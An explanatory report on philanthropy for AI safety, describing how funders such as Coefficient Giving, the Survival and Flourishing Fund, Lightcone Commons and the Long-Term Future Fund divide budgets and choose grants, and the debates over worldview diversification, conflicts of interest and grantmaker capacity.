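They disagree first about how likely catastrophe is, both within and between the communities. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while Ord puts the risk this century at 10%. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, surveyed people who worked on AI risk, and a commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* observed that their answers were notably higher than Ord's and Carlsmith's. Effective altruists surveyed attendees of an event in February 2026, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100.

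The choice between working with AI companies and trying to stop them depends heavily on this number. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended joining them in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If everyone worried about the risks left the industry, he argued, progress would barely slow, because the remaining companies do not believe in the dangers or do not mind them. He thinks Anthropic shows that a company can compete with the leading AI developers and still prioritize safety. MIRI's leaders reply that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so even a careful company would lose control of one. They want governments to halt development by international agreement.

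If careful builders would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, it makes good sense for worried people to join them, but if they would cut it from 98% to just 96%, the only policy worth much effort is to prevent anyone from building the technology. Karnofsky's argument also assumes that a safety-minded company does little to speed up its rivals, which is hard to check from inside one. The division only roughly follows the line between the movements, since many rationalists work at AI companies and some effective altruists campaign for a pause.

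Rationalists and effective altruists also differ over how much reputation should matter. Karnofsky noticed early on that the people around LessWrong cared less about politeness than about arguing a question out, and he liked them for it. Many of them still feel that a community begins to give up its main advantage when it weighs how a true statement will look. Effective altruists became more guarded after FTX collapsed. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill criticised the resulting "PR mentality" and argued that the movement would be controversial whatever it did, so it might as well be brave and honest.

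Good Ventures stopped funding some rationalist projects, partly out of concern for Moskovitz's reputation. When people on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, he asked whether, after twenty years, they might have more than one such foundation to negotiate with if the brand were less toxic. The question was fair, because a movement that wants money and new laws needs the goodwill of people who do not share its manners. But grantees who depend on one donor have reason to keep quiet about anything that might embarrass that donor, and belief in AI risk was itself embarrassing in the early days.

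## Dividing one budget between rival moral views

A foundation can accept that AI might kill everyone and still not know how much to spend on preventing that. If it judges every grant by one measure of good, it will probably spend nearly all of its money on this or nearly none. Coefficient Giving avoids both extremes through "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews that its staff find plausible. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality or how to reason when the facts are unclear, and it is often hard to tell which.

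### Why one measure picks one cause

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and is choosing between malaria nets, campaigns to get hens out of cages, and AI safety. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated that $100 spent on nets bought about one extra year of human life, and that each dollar spent on the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If this made each hen's life 25% better for two years, $100 spent on the campaigns did as much good as over 10,000 extra years of hen life.

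For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply that $100 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. The remaining assumptions are only for illustration. A hen counts for 0.5% of a person. The catastrophe is extinction, which would cost each person alive today 40 years and each of 10¹⁴ future people 70. Each cause can absorb the whole sum without its returns falling. The table shows how many years of human life, or their equivalent, the $100 million buys:

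| Who counts | Malaria nets | Hen campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 million | 0 | 320,000 |
| People and animals alive today | 1 million | 50 million | 320,000 |
| The same, plus future people | 1 million | 50 million | 7 billion |

A different cause comes first in each row, and a strict maximiser would give it the whole budget. Doubts about longtermism barely strengthen the case for the other causes. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that future people count in this way must still credit AI safety with about 70 million years, which is more than the figure for hens.

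### Three buckets

In 2018 Open Philanthropy published a tentative plan to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own values:

- The longtermist bucket judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation.
- The near-termist, human-centred bucket judges them by how much they improve people's lives, over something like the next fifty years.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive bucket covers the same period, but generally counts a fish, bird or mammal as at least 1% of a person.

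Staff compare a grant only with others in its own bucket. An AI proposal has to beat the weakest grant that the longtermist bucket would otherwise make, but staff don't have to compare it with buying bed nets. Longtermists also disagree about how much animals matter, but Open Philanthropy expected both camps to want much the same grants, so it treated them as one group.

Suppose the foundation with $100 million puts $50 million in the longtermist bucket, $30 million in the human-centred one and $20 million in the animal one. It then lowers the risk of extinction by one in two million, adds 300,000 years of human life through nets, and does as much good for hens as two billion years of hen life. A strict longtermist will object that the foundation has given up half the good it could have done.

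The human-centred bucket might not buy nets at all. If the risk of catastrophe were Carlsmith's 5% instead of the 0.1% used in the table, AI safety would save 16 million years of life among people now alive, and the bucket would go to AI even though it ignores animals and future generations. Open Philanthropy recognised that its main buckets might leave little for conventional giving, so it planned to keep about 10% of its capital for "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that can be defended without exotic or speculative reasoning. In practice this meant GiveWell's top charities, which got $75 million for 2017. The plan also set aside at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, partly to build expertise that would be useful under any worldview.

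### The case for splitting the money

One argument for splitting the budget is that each cause runs into diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field like AI safety, and that ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much good. If $10 million does five units of good under the best of ten worldviews and one unit under each of the others, then putting $100 million into the best achieves ten units, while splitting it equally achieves fourteen.

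This works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. With the same returns, the even split loses once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest, and in the table AI safety is 140 times as good as the hen campaigns. Karnofsky accepted this limitation but thought that, all things considered, the plausible worldviews were roughly similar in value. His guess about AI safety is also out of date. Coefficient Giving now spends far more than tens of millions a year on it and still finds projects it wants to fund, probably because the field has grown.

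A better reason for buckets is that the ratios in the table may not mean much. Suppose someone thinks a hen is equally likely to matter 1% as much as a person or practically not at all. If they set the value of a person at 1, a hen is worth 0.5% on average, and the campaigns easily beat nets. If they set the value of a hen at 1 instead, a person is worth either 100 or, say, a billion. The average is then about 500 million, and nets easily win. The same beliefs produce opposite budgets depending on which species' value is set at 1. Open Philanthropy found it more natural to use a person as the unit but could offer no clear principle for doing so, and it saw the same difficulty in weighing future people against present ones.

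Some people also reject longtermism because they distrust speculative calculations in general. Giving their doubt a probability, multiplying by 10¹⁴ lives and sending the money to AI does not answer them, because it uses the method they object to.

In the plan's example, a $1 million grant for a rare disease would improve two million years of human life, about a thousand times as many per dollar as the best ordinary health charities. Hen campaigns would still do more than twice as much good by the common measure, so a funder who strictly maximised that single measure would refuse the grant. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for making it. Many people would agree, though a committed maximiser could reply that intuition led donors to neglect hens.

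Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* adds an argument from fairness. It compares the buckets to ten friends with different favourite causes who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings equally. On Karnofsky's guess about returns, a tenth of the money achieves half as much for a cause as the whole sum would. The winner therefore gives up half of what they could have achieved, while each of the others achieves half instead of nothing. But Moskovitz and Tuna never made such a deal with anyone, and it is debatable whether an imaginary one binds them. They also decide which causes to include, and supporters of those left out, such as cathedrals or endangered beetles, might have wanted to join the deal.

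The practical arguments for dividing a budget are less ambitious and more convincing. A foundation that funds several causes will already have staff who know the others if it changes its mind in ten years, and in the meantime it can advise donors with different priorities. It can also learn more about its own judgement, because a campaign against cages wins or loses within a few years, whereas grants to prevent an AI catastrophe may never produce a visible success.

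Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made no sense for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Who sets the shares

Open Philanthropy called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" and used it only as a starting point. It wanted to give more to worldviews that staff found more plausible, and to those with more at stake if they were true. It also imagined that longtermists and near-termists might make deals, such as agreeing to enlarge the longtermist bucket if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out higher than expected and shrink it if the risk turned out lower. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all its capital for longtermist causes, because the opportunities looked unusually good and other donors were neglecting them.

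There is no formula for choosing a 50% share over 30% or 80% based on these considerations. The plan was for interested staff to write down their preferred shares and discuss their differences. Moskovitz and Tuna, the funders of Good Ventures, would then make the final decision.

Tuna's account suggests that the donors have deferred a good deal to their advisers, whom they also chose, rather than simply imposing their own tastes. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), she recalled that for most of her time as a donor she cared most about global health and did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She came to share it by watching the technology advance and by trusting the staff who knew it best.

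Fixed shares can waste money, as Nuño Sempere (2023) argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose an extra $1 million for malaria would save 100 lives this year but only 60 next year, while an extra $1 million for AI safety would buy two units of safety this year and five next year. If a funder moved $1 million from AI safety to malaria this year and the same amount back next year, the result would be 40 more lives saved and three more units of safety. Both worldviews would gain, whatever the exchange rate between lives and safety, but fixed annual budgets rule out the swap.

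The 2018 plan partly avoids this, because it divides capital as well as annual budgets. The funder could spend more from the malaria bucket this year and less next year, and do the reverse with the AI bucket. The plan also allowed trades between buckets, which Sempere regards as a patch, since their terms would depend on how stubbornly each side bargained. He would prefer a funder to estimate the relative value of each cause and then equalise returns, and he thinks the research needed would cost under $10 million. But he concedes that estimates for speculative longtermist work are still very rudimentary, and more research would not settle whether the unit of value should be based on the person or the hen.

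Open Philanthropy's staff also had doubts about worldview diversification. A critic argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that animal welfare, which was getting about 17% of near-termist money, should get most of it. Emily Oehlsen, who led the global health and wellbeing grants, agreed that Open Philanthropy had explained little of its thinking on this. When asked what would happen if helping either people or animals proved far more cost-effective, she said staff were unsure whether to equalise returns between the two or keep to worldview diversification.

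Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026 still contains both ideas. In it, Berger endorses equal returns but sees some zero-sum decisions "across worldviews and funds". The buckets are best understood as a compromise in which staff maximise only where they trust their units of measurement and otherwise use judgement.

### Chappell's revision

The philosopher Richard Chappell likes worldview diversification but thinks the human-centred bucket has weak foundations. It needs a reason to ignore both animals and future people, and he finds neither exclusion very plausible. A consistent near-termist might even have to put shrimp before poor people. He would replace the three buckets with these:

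- High-impact long shots, such as reducing existential risk.
- Reliable growth in what humanity can do, which includes most global health work.
- Pure reduction of suffering, which includes most animal welfare work.

Global health belongs here because healthy people work, raise families and solve problems, even if nobody can trace the benefits. How much a funder gives to long shots then depends mainly on how far it trusts explicit estimates of expected value, and Chappell thinks reasonable people can be unsure about that. His scheme also deals with the problem that Carlsmith's 5% creates for the human-centred bucket. Under it, AI safety is a long shot whether the aim is to save people alive today or their descendants, so money meant for reliable work cannot go to it.

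Chappell called the change conservative in practice, but some forum readers disagreed. A funder that wanted to build human capacity might favour patients likely to contribute more, which would count against the very poor. It might also be as willing to pay for extra births as for fewer infant deaths. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that those countries would probably still come first. Another reader objected that many people who pay to save a child do it for the child's sake, whatever the child goes on to achieve. That seems right, so Chappell has found a more defensible reason for a global health budget than the one most of its supporters have.

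### How the split has moved

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024. By its own figures, the share going to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to roughly a third in 2025, and funding for these areas is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Adding biosecurity, which got $65 million in 2025, brings that year's share to about two-fifths. This is less than the half that Open Philanthropy expected in 2018, but the 2018 figure was for all its capital over many years, and some longtermist grants fall outside these categories.

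Global health funding then jumped even more. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed over the previous decade. The new sum is more than twice the $418 million GiveWell granted from all its donors in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

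Coefficient Giving could give more to one cause without giving less to the other because it had more money to divide. In December 2025 it reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% in two years. It calls the GiveWell money a one-off surge but intends to keep expanding its AI grants for as long as it finds projects worth backing, so the similar sums in one year don't mean that it now values nets and AI safety equally.

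The donors' wishes also mattered, alongside the expected future donations and the gap between the two organisations' funding bars. Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving gave that preference more weight in 2026. Another reason was that GiveWell can distribute a great deal of money without taking up much of Coefficient Giving's staff time.

Berger's further reason was that GiveWell's safer grants add a modest form of worldview diversification. GiveWell mostly funds direct services with good evidence behind them, whereas Coefficient Giving's own health grants include riskier bets on policy and research. His colleague Otis Reid disagreed. He thinks comparing the two organisations' bars already takes this difference into account, a view closer to a strict maximiser's.

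The donations that Coefficient Giving expects for its health budget depend on volatile assets. These probably include shares in AI companies, since Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to bring a surge of new philanthropy. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the organisation judged that this funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. A slump in AI companies could therefore hurt malaria programmes as well as AI safety. Worldview diversification, which protects a foundation against being wrong about morality, does little to protect its causes from a fall in its donors' wealth.

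### Separate funds for outside donors

For most of its history, Coefficient Giving mainly divided one couple's money. When it changed its name in November 2025, it also turned its programmes into separate funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Donors can now support AI safety without paying for hen campaigns, or the reverse. They can also ask for a custom list of grants. Outside donors gave over $100 million through Coefficient Giving in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, around a fifth of that year's total.

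Coefficient Giving still allocates money across several worldviews, but it accepts that outside donors may shift the overall split away from the one it would choose. If outside donors gave $50 million to AI safety, though, Good Ventures could move $50 million of its own from AI to global health, leaving each cause's total unchanged. Under the rule of equal returns, Good Ventures should move some money this way, because the next AI grant does less good once the best ones are funded. An outside donor who wants to increase total funding for AI safety therefore needs to know how Good Ventures would respond.

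## How individual AI safety grants are chosen

AI safety funders choose grants in different ways. Coefficient Giving leaves the decision to paid staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has part-time evaluators compete for its donors' confidence, and the Long-Term Future Fund relied on a committee. Some donors give one person a budget to distribute. These methods differ a good deal in speed and in how many people have to agree, but nobody has shown that one of them picks better projects than the others.

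### Staff-led grants at Coefficient Giving

AI proposals reach Coefficient Giving's staff in three ways. Some answer a call for proposals for the kind of work the organisation wants. Others come from past grantees who want more money. The rest begin with the staff, who look for something the field lacks and recruit a founder to provide it. According to Manifund, most grants come from the staff's own research rather than from applications.

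Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls to free up time for it. In autumn 2026 it still had open calls for training programmes and events, and promised decisions within three months. It had also launched Project Tailwind, which offers would-be founders $200,000 to $2 million to start an AI safety organisation and much larger sums to expand one.

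At Coefficient Giving, one staff member, the grant investigator, studies each proposal and recommends an amount. Under changes announced in September 2026, a typical grant needs active approval from only one other person, because the organisation wanted whoever knows most about a grant to make the decision. It also shortened its investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. The faster process benefited Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation about the grant to approve an initial $10 million.

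Twelve days is long enough to confirm that mathematicians admire Tsimerman, but not to learn much about whether he will run an institute well or whether his colleagues will want to change fields. Coefficient Giving can accept such doubts because it practises hits-based giving, which tolerates many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Suppose a funder can back ten safe projects that each do two units of good, or ten risky ones, of which nine will achieve nothing and one will do 50 units. The risky set does two and a half times as much good in total.

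This reasoning favours quick decisions by few people, since a large committee will often include someone who objects to an unusual idea. But it also makes a funder hard to judge, because nine failures in a row look the same whether the staff have poor judgement or the tenth project is about to succeed. The arithmetic also leaves out any harm a failed grant does beyond the money lost. An AI safety project can, for instance, help companies build more capable systems, and a funder has to subtract that harm from its successes.

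### How the S-process divides the money

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two colleagues developed the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, each round has four to twelve evaluators, and the donors always make the final decision. Applicants first have to persuade one of about 40 "Speculators", who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick advance grants. Receiving an advance grant guarantees a place in the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

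Each evaluator then draws a curve for every application, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls this curve a marginal utility function. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much good he expects from letting each of them direct another dollar. The software uses all the curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves over several meetings, and the donor can make final adjustments.

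Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the allocation itself from his experience of four rounds as an evaluator. Everyone takes turns, and each person's money goes to whatever is still worth most on that person's own curves. Suppose a donor has $500,000 and two evaluators, Ruth and Felix. They have scored three projects, and the invented numbers give the value of the first, second and third $100,000:

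| Project | Ruth | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 7, 4 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Fellowship | 6, 5, 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 3 |

The donor values successive sums of $100,000 in Ruth's hands at 10, 8, 6 and 3, and in Felix's at 9, 5 and 2. The five highest numbers are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5, so Ruth directs $300,000 and Felix $200,000. If Ruth goes first, the turns run as follows:

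1. Ruth gives the lab its first $100,000 (10).
2. Felix would have started with the lab too, but its second $100,000 is worth only 3 to him, so he chooses the policy group (7).
3. Ruth gives the lab its second $100,000 (7).
4. Felix gives the policy group its second (6).
5. Ruth prefers the fellowship (6) to a third payment to the lab (4).

The lab and the policy group receive $200,000 each, and the fellowship receives $100,000. If Felix had gone first, he would have paid for the lab's first $100,000 himself, and the policy group would have received only half as much. When Mowshowitz first served in 2021, the real software moved money in steps of $1,000. With steps that small, the order hardly matters, and people who like the same project end up sharing its cost.

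Ruth thinks the policy group is worthless, yet it gets as much as her favourite. A project needs only one enthusiast with a budget, not a majority. This helps unusual ideas, but it also exposes the process to the optimiser's curse, because a project can get money from one person who overrates it even if the other eleven judge it correctly. To partly correct for this, the Fund adds an imaginary evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of everyone's. In the example, it would score the first $100,000 at 5 for the fellowship and 3.5 for the policy group.

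The curves also favor applicants who ask for a lot. In 2021, evaluators entered the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between those points curved. Suppose the line is straight and the first dollar is worth 10. If a group can use $200,000, the next dollar after its first $100,000 is worth 5. If it can plausibly use $1 million, that dollar is worth 9, and the group goes on attracting money for much longer. Mowshowitz advised applicants that year to ask for large sums and have a credible plan for spending them.

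### The 2026 round

The Fund's main round of 2026 had three panels. The Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered, while the Main Track had a general brief. Manifund gives the results, which the Fund had revised slightly downwards by mid-October:

| Source of recommendations | Evaluators | Estimate | Result |
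|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | none | $10.40 million |
| Total | 12 | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

The total was more than twice the top of the estimate. Moskovitz, the new second donor, contributed $29.03 million, but Tallinn's $34.10 million alone would have exceeded the estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tends to underestimate. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the main rounds from late 2022 to 2024 and the 2025 round all exceeded their estimates.

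Each Freedom Track evaluator directed over $10 million on average, while each Main Track evaluator directed a little over $2 million. The most likely explanation for the gap is that donors trusted the Freedom Track's evaluators to fund whatever they thought best, rather than that donors especially wanted to support freedom. Evaluators may fund any eligible application, whatever its track. In the 2025 round, the Freedom Track also had an estimate of $2–4 million and directed $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone.

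Evaluators in the round had about 200 applications to assess, up from about 120 in 2025. The organisers told them to expect 30 hours of work, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time. Another evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the applications were so long that he probably read none in full, and that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. He also found that some evaluators' curves did not reflect their views. One experienced evaluator's curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million until he objected to them. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision.

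Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, disputed some of this, saying that evaluators only had to skim most applications and form opinions on 50, and that they did divide the work among themselves. The critic had also complained that the software deleted his notes, and the company's records showed that the software had reverted one note and cut three short.

A more serious problem concerned who could block a grant. The company reserves the right not to handle grants whose risks it thinks outweigh their benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and it first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication and describes the panel as purely advisory. Ethan Ashkie, the company's chief executive,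 took responsibility and admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also admitted that the company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators recommended.

The Fund withdrew its recommendation to fund the researcher John Wentworth on October 3, three days after announcing the results, citing public statements he had made that it called contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant.

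### What Lightcone Commons changed

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) kept the core of the S-process and dropped much of the rest. Evaluators submit a "funding order", a list of where they would put each successive sum if all the money were theirs. When two of them want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so neither has to go first. In the example, Ruth would pay $60,000 of the lab's first $100,000 and Felix $40,000. Ruth's remaining money would bring the lab to $200,000 and the fellowship to $140,000, and Felix's would give the policy group $160,000.

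Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and the application form has four required parts. Evaluators can skip subjects they know nothing about and do not have to attend meetings. There are no tracks, and individuals, companies and charities can all apply, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires individual researchers to find a charity to sponsor them. Donors can read the applications and most evaluations before they commit any money. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes another 3%, with discounts for large donors.

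Habryka also ruled out vetoes, so no donor or evaluator can stop another from funding a project. His staff may refuse to process a payment, but the donor can then send the money directly. He keeps some influence by selecting the evaluators himself, apart from any whom donors bring with them.

Applications for the first round closed on August 23, and Habryka had promised recommendations by about October 23. Manifund found no published results on November 1, although at least one grantee had announced its award. The platform expected to move about $45 million in all. Habryka wants to hold rounds every month, which he thinks would cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

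### The committee that closed

A part-time committee chose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and anyone could apply without an introduction. The fund's managers spent most of their time on research or running organisations, on the theory that people who do such work judge it well. They scored applications and used the average score as a measure of quality. Averaging favours projects with broad, moderate support over those with one strong advocate, which the S-process favours. In a typical early round, in November 2020, the fund supported ten projects with up to $355,000 in total. It eventually made more than 820 grants and was the first funder for many recipients.

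By 2025 the fund had slowed to 20 grants a year, from 100 to 200 in earlier years. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it in August 2026. Other funders had opened programmes for small grants, and the managers thought they had better uses for their time. Processing small grants quickly requires full-time staff, but Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking leaves people enough room to develop deep views about the field.

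He also found the legal side tiring. Many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics. These grants created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent, and over time he let those risks influence which grants he would consider. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within it. He preferred to retire the fund's name because he thought its record belonged to particular people and a new team had not earned it.

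The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head. The old fund's managers gave the new fund about $0.9 million of their remaining $3.7 million and set aside the rest for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The new fund makes early-stage grants, typically below $150,000, for technical AI safety and AI governance. It supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved, and expects to make few grants on subjects such as the sentience of digital minds.

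The old fund had already drifted towards AI, so the change of scope mostly made the rules match the spending. But people who want to reduce the risk of nuclear war and have no interest in AI have lost a place to apply. Donors to the new fund no longer have to care about the far future. As of November 1, the new fund had published no grants, but it has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

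### Regranting and small fast grants

In regranting, a donor gives a trusted person a budget to grant without anyone else's approval. The Speculators do this for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, while other applicants waited for the main round. Manifund's own regrantors work in public, on a site where anyone can read the proposals. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund that aims to decide on proposals within a week.

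A person who chooses grants alone can act before a researcher takes another job, but has nobody to catch mistakes. Lightcone Commons tries to keep that speed and add a check. Its "direct grantors" can give money at once, and if the next round supports the same project, the first dollars allocated to it refill the grantor's budget. If a grantor advances $10,000 to a project and the evaluators later like it, the grantor gets the whole sum back to spend again. A grantor with poor judgement would gradually run out of money, unless a donor topped up the budget.

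BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, makes many more grants, and they are much smaller. By November 1, 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" worth about $3.5 million, an average of just under $3,000. Applicants need about 15 minutes for the form and wait five days on average. Another programme helps people switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. It had made 95 grants by then, averaging about $59,000, and typically takes 12 days. In September Coefficient Giving handed its own career-change programme over to BlueDot.

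Light checking makes sense for small grants. If a grantmaker costs $500 a day, spending two days investigating a $3,000 request would cost a third of the amount requested. Light checking is harder to defend for grants near the career programme's maximum of $200,000, where the same two days would cost about 0.5% of the grant.

### Conflicts of interest

Few people know AI safety well enough to judge proposals, and they have often worked or lived with the applicants or applied for the same money. In the 2021 S-process round, evaluators declared their conflicts and voted on how to treat them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but not fund it. Mowshowitz noted that this restriction mattered less than it might seem, because any other evaluator could fund the applicant.

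In the 2025 round, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, the president and chief executive of MIRI, were two of the six Main Track evaluators. MIRI was recommended for $1.607 million, of which only $46,000 came from the Main Track and nearly all the rest from the Freedom Track. That split is what one would expect if the two men had recused themselves. But recusal rules cannot stop evaluators from thinking well of colleagues after months of discussion with them. Three evaluators that year chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders could not check their connections.

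The 2026 advisory panel has the same difficulty. Its members include the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, each of which received a recommendation in the 2025 round, and some of the proposals it reviews may come from organisations that compete with its members for staff or donors. The company reports how many opinions were positive and negative but keeps each member's answers private. Members can therefore speak freely, but a rejected applicant can't find out whether a rival spoke against them.

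Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators a percentage of the money they direct, so someone who directs $5 million can earn $100,000. This may attract better people and more careful work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. A former evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund worries about this incentive in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. Habryka replied that evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation, so they tend to present a united front to the donor. Both pressures are real, and open criticism probably helps most when the critics disagree about more than the talent of people they know.

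Habryka helped to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which then sent most of its remaining money through his platform, where he is also an evaluator. Lightcone waived its fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules also have a drawback, because funders can often best judge the applicants they know best, and a ban on funding friends stops them from using that knowledge. Scott Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications in its latest round, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) mentions complicated conflicts of interest as one reason for turning down good ideas.

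### Is grantmakers' time the bottleneck?

Muehlhauser, of Coefficient Giving, argued in spring 2026 that the field had far more money than people who could spend it well. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. His organisation often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it does harm.

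Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation may have a gap in its budget for many reasons. It may want other donors, its next project may fall below the bar for funding, it may have found a use for more money since its last grant, or it may be waiting for staff to get to its file. He also said he doubted some of the Fund's grantees because of private facts he knew about them. His new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacked and finding founders, which takes much longer than responding to applications.

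The two men were partly describing different jobs. A temporary evaluator can increase the budget of a well-known group, and money may well be the limit on that work. Mowshowitz would have been happy for his 2026 choices to receive far more than the round had to give, whereas in 2021 every evaluator would have returned a substantial part of the total if they had been spending it alone. Creating an organisation takes months of somebody's attention, and an evaluator who will return to another job after the round cannot promise a founder future support.

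Others doubt that grantmakers are the main shortage even there. Parikh thinks the field most needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed, and that more hours of evaluation would not supply them. The Transformative AI Fund's launch announcement argued that organisations and founders were scarcest, and that small early grants could produce more of both by making it less risky to try. If that is right, a funder that hires more grantmakers will soon have them competing for the same few founders. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint, after cutting its approval steps. It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that solving its staff shortage will make the shortage of people to work on projects more obvious.

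### Evidence that one method picks better grants

No funder has tested two selection methods by giving both the same applications and budget and comparing the results years later. The evidence is mostly participants' opinions. The critic of the 2026 round guessed that the S-process achieves over half of what a better system could with the same money. Mowshowitz agreed with his specific complaints but was more positive overall.

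In the 2025 round, all three panels could fund any eligible application, but their allocations differed widely. SecureDNA received $1.423 million from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track. For MIRI, the proportions were reversed. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $318,000 from the Fairness Track, $7,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track. These gaps exaggerate the disagreement, because once one panel has funded a project, the others have less reason to add money, and conflicts of interest may explain part of the gap for MIRI. Still, the gaps suggest that the choice of evaluators affects the outcome at least as much as the algorithm does.

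*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a foundation with permanent staff can follow a grantee for years, keep sensitive projects private and make a grant conditional on the grantee doing something differently, all of which is harder for a panel that changes every year. Survival and Flourishing Corp replied that three to six evaluators usually return each year, and that its staff and Speculators provide continuity. But staff who follow a grantee for years may grow attached to it, and at Coefficient Giving only one other person now has to agree to the grant.

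Some funders avoid having to predict how research will turn out by paying for work that already exists. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, and by October 2026 it had paid $75,000 in prizes for finished work. Its judges still have to decide which papers matter, but they can read the papers first. Prizes do little to help researchers who need income while they work.

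A cheaper test would be to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, finished distributing $1 million. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the money reached 33 projects. If the endorsed projects that got nothing do as well over the next few years as the funded ones, then either the reviewers could not tell which were more promising or the grants made little difference.

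## How much money, from whom, and what happens when a donor leaves

In 2014 the whole field of AI safety spent less than $2 million. In 2025 known funders gave it roughly $570 million, nearly three-quarters of it through Coefficient Giving, and they expect to give about three times as much in 2026. Most of the growth has come from a few very rich people, so a group that loses its main donor has few others to ask. Many groups faced this problem at once when FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and a smaller number did when Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects in 2024.

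### The early donors

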